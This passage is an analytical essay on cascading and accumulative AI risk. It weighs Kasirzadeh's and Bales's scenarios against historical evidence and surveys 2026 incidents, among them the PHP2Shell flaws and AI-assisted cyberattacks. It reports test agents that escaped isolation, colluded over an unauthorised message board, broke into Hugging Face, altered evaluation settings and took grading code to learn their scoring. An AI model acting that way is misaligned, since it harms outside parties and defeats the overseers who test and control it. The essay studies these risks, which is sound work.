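Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with an imaginary world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and fake content is so common that rational public debate is almost impossible.

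An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This account of a cascade is clear, but the trigger is so large that it hides the effect of the slow decline. Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. To see how much the earlier damage mattered, we would need to imagine the same attack on a world with secure jobs, trusted news and cooperative governments.

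Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent loss. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can spread worldwide, but it offers little evidence that the damage would be permanent, since trade, travel and schooling resumed within a few years.

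### Criticism and later work

The most direct criticism comes from the philosopher Petr Jedlička. His *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines Kasirzadeh's scenario and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them. He objects that in both accounts, feedback only makes things worse and people hardly resist.

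He points out that new technology has often met organised opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their laws and institutions differ, which would make a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

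This criticism is fair, but it shouldn't reassure us much. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kasirzadeh also allows for temporary recoveries, although her scenario gives them little attention. Resistance can also become a crisis. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has harmed, and thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious upheaval.

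The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines systemic risks as those that arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from what AI can do. One possibility it discusses is that many people could lose some of their independence and skill at making decisions, with the effects building up across economic and political systems until they cross a threshold. The report calls this "highly speculative" and adds that researchers have no good way to detect or measure it. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, so its caution deserves weight, but without a good way to measure the effect, we can't rule it out.

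Other recent work describes the process in more detail but doesn't supply the missing measurements. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a flowchart in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford basic necessities. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) considers harm that builds up through repeated everyday use of AI, and calls its scenario an illustration rather than evidence.

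Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses a financial crisis to explain why such harm could be hard to notice. After decades of deregulation, banks kept less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Individual problems therefore caused little alarm until reserves throughout the system were too low. If AI weakens society in the same way, we could infer little about its fragility from a long period without disasters.

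Taken alone, this argument is a little too convenient, because someone who believes in hidden fragility can treat both calm and trouble as evidence for it. To avoid this problem, Vredenburgh suggests testing social systems the way central banks now test commercial banks, by working out how they would cope with a sudden shock. For instance, a hospital could practise working without its AI tools for a week. If it coped as well as it had five years earlier, that would be evidence against a slow loss of resilience.

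### More shocks, faster recovery

Overlapping shocks offer a simple way to compare AI's harms with its benefits. With one shock a decade and a two-year recovery, the formula 1 − exp(−λτ) gave an 18% chance that another shock would arrive before recovery was complete. AI might change either the rate of shocks or the recovery time:

| Effect of AI | Shocks per century | Recovery time | Chance of overlap after each shock | Overlaps per century |
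|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 years | 18% | 1.8 |
| Recovery twice as fast | 10 | 1 year | 10% | 1.0 |
| Twice as many shocks | 20 | 2 years | 33% | 6.6 |
| Twice as many shocks, recovery twice as fast | 20 | 1 year | 18% | 3.6 |
| Twice as many shocks, recovery twice as slow | 20 | 4 years | 55% | 11.0 |

If AI doubles the number of shocks but halves recovery time, the chance of an overlap after any one shock returns to 18%. Overlaps still happen twice as often as before because there are twice as many shocks. To bring them back to 1.8 a century, AI would have to cut recovery from two years to less than six months.

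These inputs are invented. AI could also prevent shocks. Bengio and colleagues describe several ways it might strengthen a society's defences, including improving disaster forecasts, helping to detect outbreaks, speeding up the development of vaccines and drugs, and finding software flaws before attackers do. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for such flaws, reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit one.

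But the same abilities can help attackers. A tool that finds flaws for a software company can also find them for a criminal. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. They also report that there is little evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks. AI's contribution to recovery is therefore about as uncertain as its contribution to crises.

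Speeding up one part of a recovery may achieve little if other parts remain slow. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. If AI restored a city's power in a day while its water took a month, people would still wait a month for normal life to resume.

Societies could also come to depend on AI for recovery and then lose it during a crisis. Suppose that a society faces 20 shocks a century and that AI cuts recovery from two years to one after half of them. The other half disable the AI tools, and recovery takes four years because people have forgotten how to manage without them. The average chance that another shock arrives before recovery ends is then about 37%, compared with 33% for a society that never used AI for recovery and always took two years.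 Backup systems and regular practice without AI would reduce this danger.

Brian Jackson of the research organisation RAND makes a strong case for such preparation in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). He expects frequent "normal AI accidents", adapting the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that complex, tightly connected systems will inevitably fail at times. Most would fall far short of a national catastrophe, but together they could cancel much of AI's benefit. A country that recovered well might then gain more from AI than the country that developed it first. Similarly, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expects some AI disruptions to cascade through society, and calls for AI that specialises in defence and for institutions that can recover better.

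### Does history support the premises?

The idea that one crisis can exhaust the capacity to deal with another has the best historical support. Byzantium after its war with Persia, Ugarit with its forces abroad, and Yuan China after years of disaster relief were all less able to handle the next crisis. But weakened states often survive, as the Byzantine Empire did, and only about 5% of the crises in CrisisDB seem to have included a population collapse.

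Bales relies on Peter Turchin and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson for the argument about a broken social contract. Georgescu's finding that automation explains American wages better than labour supply does weakens Turchin's theory. It doesn't weaken Bales's argument, because Bales also blames automation and needs only the later step in Turchin's theory, from inequality to instability.

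That step is uncertain because Turchin's evidence comes mainly from societies that had crises. His theory also includes the government's finances, which AI could improve or worsen. His political stress index multiplies popular impoverishment, elite competition and state insolvency. Suppose that AI raises the first two by half. If economic growth also halves insolvency, the index rises by only about 13%. If insolvency instead rises by half, perhaps because the government relied on taxing wages that have disappeared, the index more than triples. We therefore can't work out how much instability the theory predicts from unemployment and inequality alone.

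The evidence for elite inaction is weaker. Bales cites Jared Diamond's argument that rulers who could escape the consequences of their decisions contributed to past collapses. Diamond's examples include Maya kings and the chiefs of Norse Greenland and Easter Island. The orderly departure from Greenland and the DNA evidence from Easter Island weaken the last two examples. The Maya are a better example, because Caracol's rulers stopped trying to limit inequality before the city fell.

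In medieval Egypt, landlords' refusal to lower rents after the Black Death helped to impoverish the country, but the Mamluk state survived for more than 150 years afterward. This suggests that protected elites who ignore their people's troubles may be more likely to cause a long setback than a collapse.

The effect of confusion is harder to test, because historians seldom blame a collapse on false information. Bales acknowledges that disinformation campaigns had probably done little to affect election results by early 2025. AI could make such campaigns more persuasive, but that is a prediction about technology, and the fall of Rome or the Ming provides little evidence about it.

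History gives the least support to the final step, from a severe crisis to a permanent catastrophe. Egypt, China and Mesopotamia all had new central governments within a few generations of famous collapses. Even where cities stayed empty for centuries, people elsewhere carried on. A global collapse might last longer because there would be no unharmed neighbours to help. But anyone who predicts a permanent one needs to explain what would prevent people from rebuilding, and neither Bales nor Kasirzadeh explains this in much detail.

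Bales's argument depends less on permanent collapse than Kasirzadeh's, because his main routes end with someone or something in firm control. There is a tension in his model, because AI first weakens governments and then gives a few of them unprecedented power. He replies that AI could weaken some states while strengthening others, or that a weak state could fall to a coup and then become a strong dictatorship. Germany followed a similar course when mass unemployment helped bring the Nazis to power in 1933.

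There is much less evidence that such power would last. Bales notes a theory that the Spanish conquered parts of South America more easily than North America because power in those parts was more concentrated, so a single blow could capture it. He uses this to suggest how AI might seize control from a few powerful people. But by the same reasoning, a highly concentrated regime could be fragile. The Nazis lost power after twelve years because foreign armies defeated them. A worldwide dictatorship would have no foreign enemies, and AI might help it detect rebels, so we can't assume it would fall as quickly.

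## Have AI failures set off cascades so far?

AI failures have set off a few small cascades. In July 2026 AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, and in October attackers used AI to help take over about two dozen firewalls. But as of 5 December 2026, no known AI-related failure had spread through a country's essential services, the kind of cascade Bales and Kasirzadeh describe in their threat models. The year's biggest scare was over flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites, but the attacks that followed did far less damage than security agencies had feared.

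### What would count

An AI-related failure would be evidence that AI can start or feed a cascade if it spread from one system to another or measurably worsened a crisis that had begun for other reasons. A chatbot that gave one customer terrible advice would do neither. "AI-related" covers both mistakes by AI systems and attacks that people carry out with AI's help.

For most recent crises, nobody has estimated how much milder they would have been without AI. Companies and armies also disclose only some of their failures, so the known cases may leave out serious ones.

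### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Two flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) explains that both lay in how PHP manages memory and handles errors, which affects nearly every request. Because so many servers run PHP, the flaws could have caused a common-mode failure on an enormous scale.

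The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, and AI did not create them. A human developer noticed the first signs of one in 2024, while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found. Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as forcing changes to the many third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

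On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to otherwise restricted cybersecurity models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). Twelve days later a Calif researcher reported a way to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. People had previously set the problem aside, and AI helped prove that it was dangerous.

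AI also added to the maintainers' workload. Between 1 July and mid-October, the security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were duplicates, invalid or impossible to reproduce. The foundation links the growing number of reports to AI-assisted research, although AI also helps the team sort them. The growing workload on a small team is a modest example of a stress that could make the next shock worse.

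The maintainers spent ten weeks preparing a repair and arranging for large web companies to receive it early. Two days before the planned release, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online. Greig reports that Calif had mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The security company Chainguard then released software containing the repair early on 21 October, which gave attackers a chance to study it before most users could install it. The foundation brought the public release forward to that day.

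Security agencies told operators to install the patch or take their systems offline, according to Kelly (2026), in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*. Many operators first had to find out whether they used PHP at all, as InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the affected sites, and Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that Japanese banks and airlines suspended services.

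These shutdowns were the most visible disruption of the episode, and they spread through warnings. If a customer could not reach a bank's website that day, the bank had probably shut it down as a precaution. Governments that banned grain exports in 2010 also spread a crisis while trying to protect their own people, but the website shutdowns were much briefer and did less harm.

### How far the attacks went

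Attackers tried very hard to use the flaws, but the number of attempts says little about the damage. Constantin gives the figures for 22 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* covers the following days, and Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) gives the last count:

| Date | What observers recorded | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
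| 22 October | Millions of attempts across the network of Cloudflare, which protects websites | Most or all of them may have failed |
| 26 October | Over 50,000 requests from more than 600 addresses in 70 countries | The targets were a laboratory's decoys |
| 26 October | 35 successful break-ins | A researcher had made his decoy servers unusually easy to attack |
| 29 October | At least six successful attacks | One security firm's observations |

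Early claims of real victims were not always reliable. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell on 23 October, then withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers got in.

The most serious known case involved Palo Alto Networks firewalls, which are meant to keep intruders out of a network. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that a suspected Chinese group took over 24 of them in attacks on targets in four countries. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the total as 25 and reports that the attackers had help from AI. In one network affiliated with the US government, the attackers moved from the firewall to target the system that manages user accounts.

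This meets the first condition for an AI-related cascade, because the attack spread from one system towards another. It also involved an interaction between two flaws. The PHP flaw let the attackers run commands on a firewall but did not give them full control, so they combined it with a flaw in Linux.

*PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the flaws potentially affected more than 22.6 million systems exposed to the internet. The 25 known victims are about one in 900,000 of those. The true number is probably higher, since careful intruders try to avoid detection, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to resemble the disaster that many people expected.

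### What contained the damage

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, gives much of the credit to the secret preparations. Despite the leaks, many of the largest hosts could install the patch before most attackers knew what to look for. The CrowdStrike outage, by contrast, came without warning.

Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days before the public release, so at least one attacker had stolen the details or found them independently before the public could protect itself. Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that advanced AI found the problem before attackers did. The early attempt weakens that claim, though it may still be true of the first discovery in August.

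The flaws were also hard to exploit. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, said officials had expected attackers to move much faster. An attack that worked on one server could fail on another with different settings. The firewall attackers solved this by writing separate instructions for each version of the firewall's software. Arghire reports that, by 30 October, attackers had not compromised any WordPress site, the most common kind of PHP website.

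Variety may therefore have protected the web, while the firewalls were easier to attack as a group because they were similar. But many WordPress sites also belonged to hosts that had received the repair early, so we can't tell how much variety protected them. The technical difficulty was not permanent either. The security firm Trail of Bits says it has built, but not published, an attack that works against ordinary servers under realistic conditions.

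Whittaker's other explanation is luck, and some of the danger remains. One analysis identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them, or about 15%, used versions that the project no longer repairs. The security group Cisco Talos suggested that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never receive the repair. Arghire reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, including one that an October repair had not fully fixed.

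Some people now wonder whether the alarm was excessive, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) discusses this question. The small number of victims doesn't settle it, because there would have been few victims whether the precautions worked or the danger was exaggerated. A useful test would compare servers that stayed online unpatched with similar servers that were patched or taken offline.

### More attacks, or linked attacks?

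Cyberattacks that use AI seem to have become more common in autumn 2026. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

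The most striking figures come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total doesn't show how many. The PHP flaws became public only after those 16 days, so the rush to exploit them cannot explain the rise.

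On 5 December, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. A failure at a power or water company is more likely to spread than a failure at most websites, because so many other systems depend on power and water. But a warning that infrastructure has been targeted is much weaker evidence of a cascade than a blackout would be.

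None of this shows that the attacks were linked, because more frequent shocks produce many more overlaps even if no shock causes another. Suppose a company suffers one serious breach a decade and needs a month to recover from each. The formula used earlier, 1 − exp(−λτ), gives a 0.8% chance that another breach happens during a recovery. If breaches become eight times as common, the chance rises to 6.4%. Over a century, the expected number of overlaps would rise from about 0.08 to about five, or roughly sixtyfold.

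Linked attacks would leave a different pattern. If intruders stole passwords from a software supplier and used them against its customers, the breach would raise the risk for those companies in particular. The 830 Japanese reports could describe hundreds of separate break-ins, or a few break-ins at suppliers that each forced many customers to file a report. Investigators would need to know how the intruders entered each company to tell which.

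### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest case of AI systems spreading trouble without human attackers happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

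OpenAI's own systems were also affected. The company says that on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code.

This was a small but real cascade. The isolation failed, agents passed information to one another, and a company uninvolved in the test suffered a break-in. As far as is publicly known, the intrusions did not disrupt essential services. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

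The numbers also make the case more worrying than an ordinary software fault. A faulty program usually repeats the same mistake, but these agents could share what they had learned and use it to go further. We don't know how well this would work outside a test, against defenders trying to stop it.

### The school strike in Minab

The deadliest possible case is also one of the most disputed. The United States and Israel began a war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Newsweek reports that Maven, a Palantir military system that uses AI, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. According to press reports citing US officials, this strike resulted from a combination of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

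Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

If the press reports are right, AI could have made the old problem of bad target data more dangerous. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, which may leave little time to notice that a file is out of date or to act on a warning. But armies can make the same kind of mistake without such a system. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on faulty maps and databases.

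To show that AI contributed to the deaths in Minab, investigators would need to find out what information Maven supplied, who checked it and whether a slower process would have caught the error. Until they do, the strike is only a plausible example of AI worsening a separate crisis.

### A forecast from finance

Financial authorities have described another possible cascade, not observed so far, in which many firms make the same mistake because they depend on the same AI models. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. Trading systems built on similar models might also react to bad news in the same way, all selling at once and driving prices down further.

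In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from major economies, also drew attention to the industry's dependence on a few AI suppliers and found that efforts to monitor that dependence were still at an early stage. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to test how firms would cope with a shock caused by AI.

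A shared AI model could plausibly lead many banks into the same mistake, since banks have often made the same bad bets without AI. How much a shared model would add to that risk depends on how closely firms follow its advice and whether they use it for important decisions or only for routine paperwork. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face show that many AI systems can act together, but those agents were communicating with one another. The supervisors worry that systems at rival banks could fail together without communicating.
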